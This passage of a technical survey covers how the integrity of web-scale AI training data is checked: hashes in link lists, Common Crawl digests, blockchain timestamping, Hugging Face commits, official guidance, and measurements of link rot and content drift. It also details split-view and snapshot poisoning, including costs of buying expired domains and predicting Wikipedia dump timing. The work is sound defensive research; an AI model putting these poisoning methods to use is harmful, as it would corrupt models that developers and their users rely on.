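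A client with SHA-256 hashes cannot compare them with the provider's if the provider published only MD5 hashes, as LAION probably did. The client would need the original files to calculate MD5 hashes, but img2dataset normally shrinks each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and saves it again, which changes its bytes. A client who downloaded LAION-5B with the standard settings would therefore have to download the whole collection again with the right settings, which takes ten machines about a week according to the tool's documentation.

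Nobody seems to have measured how many users turn the check on. Most probably keep the default settings, so a provider who wants clients to use its hashes should include the check in its recommended download command. Users would then have to choose to skip it.

### Common Crawl's files and digests

Common Crawl keeps a hash inside the stored copy of every page. Each crawl comes in three kinds of file, which *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) described when the WARC format was new to the project. WARC files contain exactly what each server sent, including the page's code and technical headers. WAT files contain facts about the page, such as its links, and WET files contain only the text that software extracted from it. *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) gives that crawl's compressed sizes as 85 tebibytes for the WARC files, 14 for the WAT files and 6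 for the WET files.

A WARC file is a series of records. Each record begins with the page's address, the time of capture and two SHA-1 hashes, which web archivists call *digests*. The *payload digest* covers the page's content. The *block digest* also covers the server's headers.

A client can retrieve a single page without downloading the whole archive. Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* explains the process, using two captures of the organisation's "Get Started" page from October 2025. The client looks up the page's address in an index, which gives the name of the archive file, the position and length of the record inside it, and the payload digest. The client then requests only that record's bytes, about 12,700 in this case, and unpacks them. The two captures were two days apart and have different digests, so a client can tell which version it has.

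To complete the check, the client would calculate the SHA-1 hash of the unpacked page and compare it with the digest. Common Crawl's example commands stop after unpacking. Skipping the check is less risky here than with a link list, because the original website's owner cannot change the stored copy. The digests mainly help detect files damaged in storage or in transit. An intruder who rewrote a page could rewrite its digest too, and only a client with an older copy of the index would notice.

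SHA-1's vulnerability to collisions matters little here, because a website owner who made two different pages with the same hash would need access to Common Crawl's storage to swap one for the other.

Clients also need to know which bytes a digest covers. Common Crawl cuts off long files, at 1 mebibyte (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and at 5 mebibytes since then. For a longer file, the digest covers only the part that Common Crawl kept, so it won't match the full file on the original website. *Common Crawl document-digest bloom filter*, a compact list of digests for 31 million PDFs and other documents in one crawl, gives the same warning about captures from before 2025. The payload digest also can't be used to check the text in a WET file, because it is computed from the page's code rather than the extracted text. To check that text, a developer would have to repeat the extraction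 from a verified page and compare the results.

The WARC format does not prescribe a hash function or a way of writing the hash. In a public discussion of the standard, ato (2022) reported finding SHA-1, MD5 and SHA-256 in files from various archives. Most archives wrote SHA-1 hashes in one alphabet and MD5 and SHA-256 hashes in another, and one program had changed its label from "sha-256" to "sha256". Because of such differences, a client that compares only the written strings could reject an intact page.

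Since July 2026, Common Crawl's index has also listed a unique identifier for each record. The identifier contains the time of capture and a random part. It makes a particular capture easier to cite, but it does not protect against tampering, because it does not depend on the page's content.

### A timestamp for 339 billion captures

Project Timestamper, an outside group, has made it much harder to rewrite Common Crawl's archive without anyone noticing. In *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026), the group announced on 7 October that it had recorded evidence of all 339 billion of Common Crawl's page captures in the Bitcoin blockchain. The captures span 18 years and take up more than 10 petabytes.

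Common Crawl's index already contained a SHA-1 hash for each capture, so the group did not have to process the pages themselves. The index stored its entries in blocks of up to 3,000. Yağmur Şahin and Arthur Edelstein, who run the project, took a few weeks to hash about 134 million of these blocks. They then submitted the block hashes in one batch to OpenTimestamps, one of the timestamping services from the previous section.

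The project's software checks a page by following the same chain upwards. It compares the page with its SHA-1 hash in the index and the index block with the project's hash, then follows that hash's timestamp to Bitcoin. This takes a few seconds and a few hundred kilobytes of data. Most of the data is probably the index block, since a Merkle proof is tiny even for a batch of this size.

The timestamp proves only that the captures existed on 26 September 2026. The project's example is a capture of Wikipedia's front page from 15 September 2026, so somebody could have altered the stored copy undetected during the 11 days in between. For a page captured in Common Crawl's first year, the gap is about 18 years. The timestamp cannot rule out that somebody altered those old pages, though there is no particular reason to suspect it.

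Şahin and Edelstein hope to timestamp future crawls as they appear, which would keep the gap short for new data. Project Timestamper relies on Common Crawl's SHA-1 hashes, so two pages crafted to share a hash would also share a timestamp. The timestamp also doesn't cover images that a page only links to. It can therefore help confirm the captions that LAION took from Common Crawl's pages, but not the images.

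### Links that contain their own hash

A dataset of references can be safe from split-view poisoning if each reference depends on the content it points to. For example, The Stack v2, a large collection of source code released in 2024, lists identifiers of files in Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, and clients fetch the files from there. Each file's identifier contains the SHA-1 hash that Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, would give it. Git calculates this hash from the file's length and contents.

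An ordinary web address identifies a location, and whoever controls that location decides what the client gets. A Software Heritage identifier is computed from the file's contents, so the client can hash whatever arrives and compare the result with the identifier. It needs no separate column of hashes and does not have to trust the server. If the archive deletes a file, the client gets nothing, but as long as the client makes the comparison, no one can pass off a different file under the same identifier without defeating SHA-1.

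This method works for code because an archive is willing and legally able to keep the files. No equivalent archive exists for most of the pictures in LAION-5B.

### Branches and commits on Hugging Face

Many providers distribute their datasets through Hugging Face, which keeps each dataset in a Git repository. Every saved version, or *commit*, has an identifier that Git calculates from the contents of all the files and the previous commit. For large files, Git stores a short note containing the file's SHA-256 hash, so the identifier depends on their contents too. A *branch* is a name, usually "main", that points to the latest commit.

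Unless a user specifies a version, Hugging Face's software downloads the current version of the "main" branch. The same line of code can therefore download different data in March and in June. A user who specifies a full commit hash will get the same files each time, or an error if the owner has deleted them.

A repository name can lead to different datasets over time. The old address for LAION's list of 2 billion English captions now opens LAION's cleaned Re-LAION version. Most users ought to prefer the new list, but a script that still uses the old name will get a different dataset from the one its author tested.

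A stranger might also take over an account name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that after someone deleted a Hugging Face account, another person could register the same name and publish a model at the old address, much like buying an expired domain. Software that loaded the model by name would then get the new person's files. Unit 42 studied models, but the risk probably extends to datasets, because their addresses also consist of an account name and a title. Unit 42 recommended requesting a specific commit. The new repository would not contain that commit, so the download would fail instead of delivering the wrong files.

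When a dataset is a list of links, naming a commit guarantees only that the list stays the same. Someone who downloads a particular commit of Re-LAION-5B gets the same addresses, captions and hashes every time, but still has to fetch the pictures from the live web.

### Official advice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in its 2025 catalogue of attacks on AI systems that providers publish cryptographic hashes and downloaders verify them. NIST (2025) calls this a basic check that nobody has used a hijacked domain to add new data to a training set. The two-sentence recommendation specifies neither a hash function nor when to make the hashes, so LAION's late MD5 hashes would meet it as easily as DataComp's SHA-256 hashes. NIST adds that filters can also remove some poisoned data, but that finding it in a very large collection may be very difficult.

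In May 2025, the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners including the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued more detailed guidance. It gives separate advice for "curated" datasets such as LAION's and COYO-700M, "collected" datasets such as Wikipedia's, and "crawled" datasets such as Common Crawl's. The agencies use "curated" for datasets in which a provider chose the items and could have hashed them, although nobody has looked through the pictures listed in LAION's datasets or COYO-700M.

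The agencies want providers of curated datasets to publish hashes and also to download the data again from time to time, inspect anything that has changed, and either remove the changed items or flag them for review. Providers could then keep good pictures that a website has merely resized, by approving the new versions and publishing their hashes. But downloading LAION-5B occupies ten machines for a week, and Carlini and colleagues found that more than half of the surviving pictures in one older list no longer matched their original hashes. A provider the size of LAION could not inspect that many changes by hand. The agencies also ask providers to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contains nothing malicious when they publish it, which is hard to do honestly for billions of pictures they haven't seen.

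For collected datasets, the agencies adopt Carlini and colleagues' proposals of a random order or a hold period, and add that clients should use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. They don't name a party that verifies Wikipedia's snapshots, so a client following this advice would have to find one or verify the snapshots itself.

For crawled datasets, the agencies recommend checking whether sources agree. A developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This would favour stock photographs and advertisements, and would exclude most personal pages and small shops, including those with pictures that appear nowhere else.

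The agencies also say that a client should sign the dataset on arrival and keep it in a database that records every change. If the client permanently crops or resizes a picture, it should store the result as a new entry. Before each training run, it should check the database's certificate and stop the run if the check fails. These steps protect the client's copy from insiders and intruders, who remain a danger even if the provider did everything right. For signatures, the agencies point to ML-DSA and a standard that relies on hash functions, both designed to resist quantum computers. A provider worried about the theoretical attack on ML-DSA therefore has an approved alternative.

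The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners take the strictest position on crawled data. They advise organisations that cannot check it thoroughly to avoid it until some system for establishing trust exists. Developers of large language models are unlikely to follow this advice, because they depend on crawled text and have no substitute of similar size.

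## Measurements of expired domains and repeat downloads

A client that leaves the hash check off is vulnerable only if someone else can take over some of the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues measured how much of each dataset a stranger could have controlled in 2022 by buying expired domains, what that would have cost, and how many people were still downloading the data. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole study, so its figures describe the web of 2022 and 2023, although people still quote them as current.

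### How the study worked

The team studied ten link lists, three of faces labelled with names and seven of captioned pictures. They looked up every domain on each list in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. They did this from two data centres in different parts of the world, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups returned no record, because a single failed lookup might only mean that the domain's provider had a temporary fault.

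Because expired names are not always for sale, the team called a name "buyable" only if it had expired and at least one registrar, a company that leases out domain names, was offering it in August 2022. They left out names held by squatters, who register domains to resell them, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive. They took prices from Google Domains in July 2023 and ranked the names by pictures per dollar. Since they looked up prices for only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset, the shares they report are minimums.

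To count downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset. Three were the available domains that hosted the most pictures, and the other three were chosen at random. Their server logged the time of each request, the picture requested and a hash of the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet). It answered every request for a picture with a "not found" error, so the domains looked to downloaders like any other dead link. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to anyone who had let it lapse by accident, but no former owner got in touch.

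The server received about 15 million requests a month, including many from ordinary visitors and web crawlers. The team counted an IP address as one download of a dataset if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on the purchased domains, including at least one on each of the six domains, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for pictures in that dataset. For the smaller Conceptual Captions set, requests came from 2,401 IP addresses in a month, and 64 of them met both conditions. The results table lists a more cautious figure of at least 29 downloads a month.

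The order of the requests is good evidence that these visitors were downloading datasets. The lists are in random order, yet most visitors requested the pictures in list order, which is hard to explain any other way. Some downloaded all of the larger Conceptual Captions set in a few hours, and others took several weeks.

### What a small budget could buy

The table gives the results. The team added the three lists from 2023 after the main study, so the 2022 lookups cannot have covered them, and these lists have no download counts.

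| Dataset | Released | Pictures (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads a month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBELICS | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | – |
| MMC4 | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | – |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | – |
| LAION-5B, English | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-5B, no identifiable language | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
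| LAION-5B, other languages | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual Captions, larger set | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
| Conceptual Captions, smaller set | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

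The best-known result is that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for $60 a year. The team chose 0.01% because earlier poisoning experiments had often needed no more.

A larger budget would have bought fewer images per dollar, because the domains with the most images per dollar would have been bought first. A budget of $1,000 is about 17 times as large as $60, but it would have bought only about five times as much of LAION-400M. Images on expired domains made up 0.71% of the dataset, and $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05%, leaving most of them unbought.

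The percentages can be misleading for small datasets such as PubFig. For $1,000, someone could have bought expired domains hosting 0.32% of PubFig, which is only about 190 pictures. The same money would have bought at least 0.01% of the English part of LAION-5B, or about 230,000 pictures.

A dataset can contain expired domains on the day it is released. Kakao Brain released COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, during the study, and the researchers checked it the same day. They found that 0.1% of its images, roughly 750,000, were already on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. Kakao Brain had spent nearly a year collecting the dataset, long enough for some of the first domains it visited to lapse. A provider that waits until release day to download and hash the images could therefore be too late for some of them.

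### Old lists and popular lists

A dataset's exposure grows with age because every year some owners stop paying for their domains, while the published list keeps pointing to them. The table broadly fits this. PubFig, which was 12 years old at the time of the lookups, had more than ten times the expired share of any part of LAION-5B.

Older datasets do not always have a higher expired share, however. COYO-700M had a higher share than both Conceptual Captions sets, which are older. One reason may be that even a new list can contain links that are years old. The face collections and the captioned sets may also link to different kinds of websites.

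Carlini and colleagues conclude that an attacker faces a trade-off between older datasets, where a larger share of the images is on domains that are for sale, and newer ones, which more people download. Their counts only weakly support the claim that newer datasets are downloaded more. The two Conceptual Captions sets had by far the most downloads, and PubFig, the oldest list, had more recorded downloads than LAION-400M.

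A dataset's size probably affects its download count at least as much as its age does. The team found that people rarely download billion-image lists in full and use smaller selections from them, such as LAION-Aesthetics. Someone who downloads only a selection will usually fail the 90% test, so the counts for LAION-5B leave out many of its users.

The counts also depend on each downloader using a single IP address. A laboratory that divided LAION-5B among ten machines, each with its own address, would probably not have been counted, because no single machine would have requested 90% of the images. This is another reason to think the figures for the largest datasets are too low.

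Over six months, the team recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The monthly minimums in the table add up to only about 690 for that period, and the team does not explain the difference. An attack might have poisoned fewer than 800 models, since one person could have downloaded several of the datasets and some downloaders may never have trained anything.

All these figures come from a single period that began in August 2022, before most of the lists had image hashes. They cover only image datasets and only one way of gaining control of an address, buying an expired domain. Hacked websites and domains held by squatters would add to the exposure. Clients who already had a copy of the data were safe from any later domain purchase.

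### Later measurements

The closest thing to an early recount is an informal check. In October 2023, the GitHub user lockfale (2023), in *what-is-a-falcon-anyway*, reported finding 4,829 expired domains after checking about half of the 112,843 domains in Conceptual Captions. That is around 9% of the domains checked. The table's figure is much lower, at 1.04%, but it counts pictures rather than domains, and most of the expired domains were probably small sites that hosted only a few pictures.

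A much larger download gives a better idea of how a list decays, although it was made to write new captions for the pictures. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) used img2dataset to fetch pictures from a DataComp list of 941 million addresses. By 3 April 2026 they had tried 372 million and received a file from 76.1% of them. Another 2.9%, about 10.9 million addresses, failed because the DNS did not recognise the name.

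That 2.9% is nearly twice the highest expired share that Carlini and colleagues found in any captioned set. DataComp's list was about three years old by then, so the result is consistent with exposure growing over time. But it doesn't measure how much of the list was for sale, since Oh and colleagues had no reason to check prices or ownership. Some of the failures may have been temporary, and others may have come from discontinued servers on domains that still had owners. The 2.9% would also exclude domains that had already passed to new owners, because those would have responded normally.

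The 76.1% also suggests that DataComp has lost more images since *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reported that fewer than 90% were available. The two teams may have tried to download different parts of the dataset, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

These downloads also show that researchers still build training sets from old link lists. *Theia* (2026) describes another case, in which a team wanted 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster photographs published as links. Whenever an address failed for good, their program tried another of the remaining 1.7 million. It also checked that each file was complete, to avoid saving partial downloads or error pages as pictures. This check is a sensible precaution against accidents, but a complete picture from a domain's new owner would presumably pass it.

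Recent papers still rely on the study that produced the original cost estimate. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats from generative AI, states in the present tense that an attacker can poison 0.01% of LAION-400M for about $60. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites the same study to argue that such attacks are practical. The attacks may well still be cheap, but the domains for sale and their prices have changed since 2023. LAION-400M also has image hashes now, so an attacker could reach only clients that do not check them.

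### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already used the method. They searched for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed since a dataset's release. For the smaller Conceptual Captions set, they had the original pictures and could compare them directly with what the addresses now returned.

Among the domains that hosted more than ten pictures, there was one match. A squatter had bought the domain and answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. A client would have received the advertisement paired with the original captions, which is bad training data but does not look like an attempt to control a model. An exact comparison using cryptographic hashes found two more suspicious domains. In both cases, the domain's record had only lapsed temporarily, and the same owner had since re-encoded the pictures.

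LAION-400M was harder to search because LAION had not kept the original images. The team instead compared CLIP embeddings, which are numerical summaries, of the originals with those of the images it downloaded in April and August 2022. By August, more than 180 million images had changed, too many to inspect, so the team checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. It found nothing malicious.

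This is decent evidence that nobody had carried out a large, obvious attack on either dataset. It is much weaker evidence against small attacks, because LAION-400M links to 5.6 million domains and the team examined well under 1% of them closely. The team also last downloaded LAION-400M before publishing the method, so the search could not have found attacks by anyone who got the idea from the paper.

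No confirmed split-view attack on an AI training set had become public by December 2026. PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning*, an entry in a catalogue of AI security cases, classes the technique as an "exercise" by researchers. The GitHub project from 2023 demonstrated the idea publicly, but lockfale reports no client that received an altered picture or model that trained on one. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found pro-Kremlin propaganda sites in Common Crawl, but the propaganda was already on those sites when the crawler visited them.

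Reese and colleagues also write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". Teams in their programme ran backdoor detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. They warn that this does not guarantee safety, and they consider detection in large language models an unsolved problem, which is a reason for caution.

Criminals exploit expired domains. Carlini and colleagues cite cases in which attackers took over the domains of defunct banks, and others in which they took over the domains of code libraries that websites still loaded and used them to spread malware. In *Echoes of the Past*, Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026) built a system to detect malicious re-registered domains in companies' network traffic. These schemes can succeed as soon as a visitor arrives. A poisoner has to wait for somebody to train a model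 on the pictures and may never learn whether the attack worked, which might explain why nobody has been caught poisoning data this way.

A victim would also struggle to notice a split-view attack. To prove one, a client would need the image it received, the original image or its hash, and a record of when the domain changed owners. With img2dataset's standard settings, the client keeps only a shrunken copy and a hash, and for many older lists nobody has the originals.

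## Measurements of harmless change and rejected data

A strict hash check discards a picture if even one byte has changed. Websites routinely shrink pictures so that pages load faster, crop them to fit a new layout, re-encode them or replace them with sharper versions. The clearest measurement of the resulting loss comes from the smaller Conceptual Captions set, where a client that required exact matches in 2023 would have kept only a third of the pictures.

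### Conceptual Captions after five years

Carlini and colleagues compared their copy of the pictures from 2018 with a 2023 download from the same addresses. Of the 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The other 1.8 million had changed in some way.

A client using the check would therefore have kept 33% of the original set and rejected 62% of the pictures it downloaded. It would have lost another 0.4 million pictures to dead links, less than a quarter of the number the check rejected.

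Nobody looked through all 1.8 million changed pictures, but nearly all the changes were probably harmless. When the team searched this set's larger domains for changed pictures and new owners, it found only a squatter's advertisement. Expired domains hosted about 34,000 of the set's pictures in 2022. Even if strangers had bought all those domains and poisoned every picture on them, the check would have discarded about 50 harmlessly changed pictures for each poisoned one. The check may still be worthwhile, since a few poisoned pictures can do more damage than many missing ones, but losing so many harmless pictures helps explain why people leave it off.

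Clients who download early lose less data. If the pictures changed at a steady rate over the five years, about 18% of the unchanged pictures still online would have changed each year. A client who downloaded a list a year after the provider hashed it would then reject 18% of the pictures it received instead of 62%. Real changes are probably less regular, because a large website can convert all its pictures at once.

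Losing some of the rejected pictures also does little harm. The captions and safety labels in a list describe the pictures that the provider saw. DataComp's CommonPool also records where software detected faces, so that the download program can blur them, as Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. If a website has since put a different photograph at the same address, the program may blur the wrong part of the new photograph, which the provider's filters have never screened for sexual content. A hash check removes these pictures along with the good ones.

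### LAION-400M and a looser comparison

Carlini and colleagues could not repeat this measurement on LAION-400M because they had only the CLIP embeddings (numerical summaries) of the original pictures. They compared these with embeddings of their own downloads from April and August 2022 using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They counted a picture as changed if the similarity was below 0.99.

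By this measure, 175 million pictures (43% of the dataset) had changed by April and 183 million (45%) by August. In August, 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed picture. The team looked for attacks and found none among the domains it examined. Many of the changes there had ordinary explanations: the original owner still ran the site, the domain was for sale, or someone had removed the content.

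The timing of the changes is strange. Within about five months of LAION-400M's release in November 2021, 175 million pictures had apparently changed, but only 8 million more changed in the next four. This could be partly because LAION downloaded the pictures some time before the release. The two teams' software may also have prepared the pictures slightly differently, which could put even an unchanged picture below the strict 0.99 threshold. If so, the counts overstate how much the web had changed.

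The embedding test can also miss changes that a hash check would catch. Re-saving a photograph at slightly lower quality always changes its hash but may barely affect its embedding. The 45% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many LAION-400M pictures a hash check would have rejected, and it could be too high or too low.

### Link rot and content drift

*Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024), a blog post on digital preservation, defines *link rot* as an address no longer working and *content drift* as an address still working but returning something different. Every client loses data to link rot, but only clients who check hashes lose data to content drift.

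Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) sampled web pages from Common Crawl for each year from 2013 to 2023 and checked whether they were still accessible in October 2023. A quarter of the pages were gone. The share was 38% for pages from 2013 and 8% for pages from 2023, as Price (2024) reports in *New Report From Pew Research*. Most of the missing pages were on websites that still worked. The whole domain had stopped working for only 9% of the sampled pages, so most missing pages did not leave behind a domain that someone else could buy.

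More recent downloads of image lists have lost more. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) reports obtaining 1.67 million of the 3.3 million pictures in the smaller Conceptual Captions set and 7.28 million of the 12.4 million in the larger one. The paper calls this "slightly fewer samples" than the originals, although half of the first set and 41% of the second were missing.

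Some of these pictures may still be online. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) used an automated browser to revisit 600 addresses that AI models had cited and that an earlier check could not classify as working or dead. Only 11% were dead, while 32% opened normally and 57% belonged to working websites that blocked access, for example with a paywall or a defence against bots. Picture addresses may behave differently, but programs that download datasets probably run into many of the same barriers, so a failed download is weak evidence that a picture has disappeared.

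Even links to a few large platforms often fail. *LAION-BVD* (2026), which presents a video dataset, tested 130 million YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion links found in Common Crawl's archives, and about 60% worked.

### A test on German university websites

In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) measured both link rot and content drift. Their dataset covers 122 million texts from German academic websites, collected in 26 crawls between 2012 and 2025. Like LAION, they publish addresses and descriptions instead of the content, because European law leaves it unclear whether they may distribute the texts. They identify each text by the first half of its SHA-256 hash, so a client can check whether a newly downloaded text is identical to the original.

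On 3 August 2026 they tried to recover 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDFs, and they weighted the results to represent the whole dataset. The table compares these results with those for Conceptual Captions. All percentages are shares of the original items.

| Data | Collected | Downloaded again | Still available | Unchanged | What had to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, smaller set | 2018 | 2023 | 88% | 33% | Image file |
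| RefinedGAW web pages | 2012–2025 | 2026 | 36% | 5% | Extracted text |
| RefinedGAW PDFs | 2012–2025 | 2026 | 40% | 23% | PDF file |
| RefinedGAW PDFs | 2012–2025 | 2026 | 40% | 8% | Extracted text |

A client that accepted only identical text would have rejected about 86% of the web pages it received. A new date or an altered footer makes a page fail, even if the article is the same.

PDFs changed much less, and 56% of those that downloaded successfully were identical to the archived files. But only 36% of the identical files yielded the same text. Idahl and colleagues extract text from PDFs with a neural network that reads images of the pages, and its output can vary with the hardware. If a provider publishes hashes only of the extracted text, clients will therefore reject many files that never changed. It would be better to publish a hash of the original file as well.

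The team could still download 75% of the web pages from June 2025, but only 19% of those from February 2013.

Many of the missing pages still existed. Websites' robots.txt files, which tell crawlers what they may fetch, now disallowed downloading 21% of the web pages in the dataset. Another 13% failed to download because the internet's domain name system no longer recognised the server's name. Probably few of those names were for sale, since the crawls covered about 150 university domains and a university can retire one server while keeping its domain.

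### Archived pages that change on display

A client who views a stored page through an archive's website may get a different hash each time, even though storing the page should prevent content drift. Aturban, Klein and colleagues tested this in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (2023) by opening 16,627 archived pages from 17 public archives 39 times each between November 2017 and January 2019. (Their summary says 442 days, but their dates are 422 days apart.) Each time they opened a page, they combined the hashes of its code, images and other files in a Merkle tree.

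Over 39 visits, 88.45% of the pages produced more than one hash, and 16.06% produced a different hash every time. About 40% had already changed by the second visit, within two days of the first.

The hashes vary because an archive's website rebuilds a page each time someone opens it. Its *replay* software takes the stored code, points the image links to the archive's own copies, and usually adds a banner. If an image is missing, the software may use a copy from another date. The pages in the study had 42 embedded files on average, and a change in any of them changed the combined hash.

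Code on one page picked the header image at random from three pictures. Another page was missing an image on the first visit, which prompted the archive to fetch it from the live web, so the image appeared the next day. A third archive used a security service that disguised email addresses differently on each visit. The researchers left banners and rewritten code out of their hashes wherever they could, but most pages still varied. They conclude that these ordinary changes can be impossible to distinguish from tampering at a large scale.

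In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) examined eight archiving services and found that all of them had weaknesses that could let a website's owner influence what the service captured or change what a snapshot showed later.

These problems do not affect the stored files. An archive can hash its WARC files and will get the same result every time. Most public archives don't let visitors download WARC files, but Common Crawl does, so its clients can avoid replay software. They should still expect some false alarms if they compare hashes from different crawls, because some crawlers store a page compressed and others store it uncompressed, which gives the same text two different hashes.

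### The case for perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash would probably have kept many of the 1.8 million changed pictures in Conceptual Captions, because it tolerates shrinking and re-encoding. It would still reject an advertisement or a picture of an error message. It is therefore the better check for a client who worries only about accidental changes.

The search for attacks on Conceptual Captions gives a little direct evidence for this, because only the cryptographic hashes raised false alarms over re-encoded pictures. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the 1.8 million pictures a perceptual hash would have kept.

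A perceptual check would stop an attacker who swapped in an unrelated photograph, but a provider should not rely on it against a skilled attacker, who can adjust a poisoned picture until it passes.

Looser checks on text have the same weakness. Idahl and colleagues also counted texts as similar if they shared at least 80% of their five-word sequences with the original. About 9% of web pages passed, compared with 5% for exact matches, and about 25% of PDFs, compared with 8%. They used this test only to measure how much had changed. It would be a weak defence, because an attacker could add a harmful paragraph to a long document and still pass.

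A better compromise might be to combine a perceptual hash with a record of who owned the domain. A client would accept every exact match, but would accept a similar picture only if the domain had not changed owners since capture. This would keep most harmless changes and still stop someone who buys an expired domain. It would not stop an attacker who breaks into a website or an owner who poisons their own pictures. Carlini and colleagues used much the same combination to search for past attacks, but nobody appears to have tested it as a defence.

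### Reviewing changes or storing copies

Providers could also periodically download their lists again, review what has changed and publish new hashes, as the NSA and its partners advise. At five seconds per picture, one person would need 2,500 hours to check the 1.8 million changed pictures in Conceptual Captions and about 127 years of full-time work to check the 183 million in LAION-400M.

Software could approve the pictures that look the same and send only the rest to a person, but an attacker could try to fool that software as they would a perceptual hash. The provider also needs something to compare the new pictures with. If it has deleted its originals and kept only cryptographic hashes, it can tell that a picture has changed, but not how. Keeping at least a small copy of each picture would be sensible, if the law allows it.

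Storing the full pictures avoids the problem. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) used copies of the two Conceptual Captions sets that had been on Hugging Face since 2021. These contained 2.9 million and 10.9 million pictures, 74% and 50% more than the team using links obtained. But if a website replaced a picture between 2018 and 2021, the copy would contain the new one.

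Storage is easiest when the provider owns the pictures. One of the creators of *TECCI* (2026), a photograph dataset for testing image editing, took all the pictures and released them under an open licence. The team distributed the files themselves because datasets made of links lose much of their value as the links stop working. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset for detecting dog droppings, also distributes its images, using file-sharing networks that identify each version by its hash, much as Software Heritage does for code.

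Providers who cannot publish their stored copies have other options. Idahl and colleagues say they may give named researchers temporary access to the full texts for non-commercial replication studies. A client could also look for missing pictures in a public archive and check them against the provider's hashes, though the gain might be small. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) estimates that its Wayback Machine has rescued about 15% of the pages that Pew found inaccessible.

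### How the surviving data differ from the original

Some kinds of pictures and pages survive better than others, so a client can't fully make up for the losses by starting with a longer list. Idahl and colleagues warn that recent pages and durable addresses are overrepresented in what a client can recover from their dataset.

The team also ranked its texts with an automatic quality score based on features such as clear writing and educational value. It could download 45% of the web pages in the top tenth, compared with 35% of the rest, partly because the top tenth contained more recent pages. Requiring an exact match made the relative difference much larger, with 11.7% of the top tenth passing and 4.3% of the rest. A strict check can therefore change the mix of a dataset as well as its size. PDFs did not show this effect, probably because unreliable text extraction caused many of the mismatches.

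Replacing lost items, as *Theia* did, does not remove the bias towards durable addresses, because every replacement comes from a website that still works. Losses also make experiments harder to compare. In 2026, two teams trained models on the smaller Conceptual Captions set, one with 1.67 million pictures and the other with 2.9 million.

Nobody seems to have compared the 1.1 million Conceptual Captions pictures that passed the hash check with the 1.8 million that failed. Busy or well-maintained websites probably re-encode their pictures more often. If so, the check would favour pictures from neglected sites. Providers and clients could easily test this by comparing the captions of the two groups, since a link list keeps the caption of every picture.

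## Reconstructions and simulations of poison captured in a snapshot

Dead links and resized pictures don't affect a stored snapshot, but it also keeps any vandalism that volunteers later remove from the live page. Copies of the snapshot spread these errors. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential early language model. Researchers also make smaller datasets from Wikipedia dumps, including a collection of questions and answers for which Carlini and colleagues count more than 30,000 downloads. Correcting the article or publishing a clean dump the next month doesn't change these copies.

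No one knows how much poison real snapshots contain, but two teams have estimated how much an attacker could get into one. Carlini and colleagues based their estimate on Wikipedia's edit history. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated comments on ordinary websites.

### Wikipedia's 2022 dumps

In 2022, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia twice a month on fixed dates. Several programs copied the articles in parallel, each in a set order and at a steady pace, and a full run took nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within an hour on average, when a run would reach a particular article.

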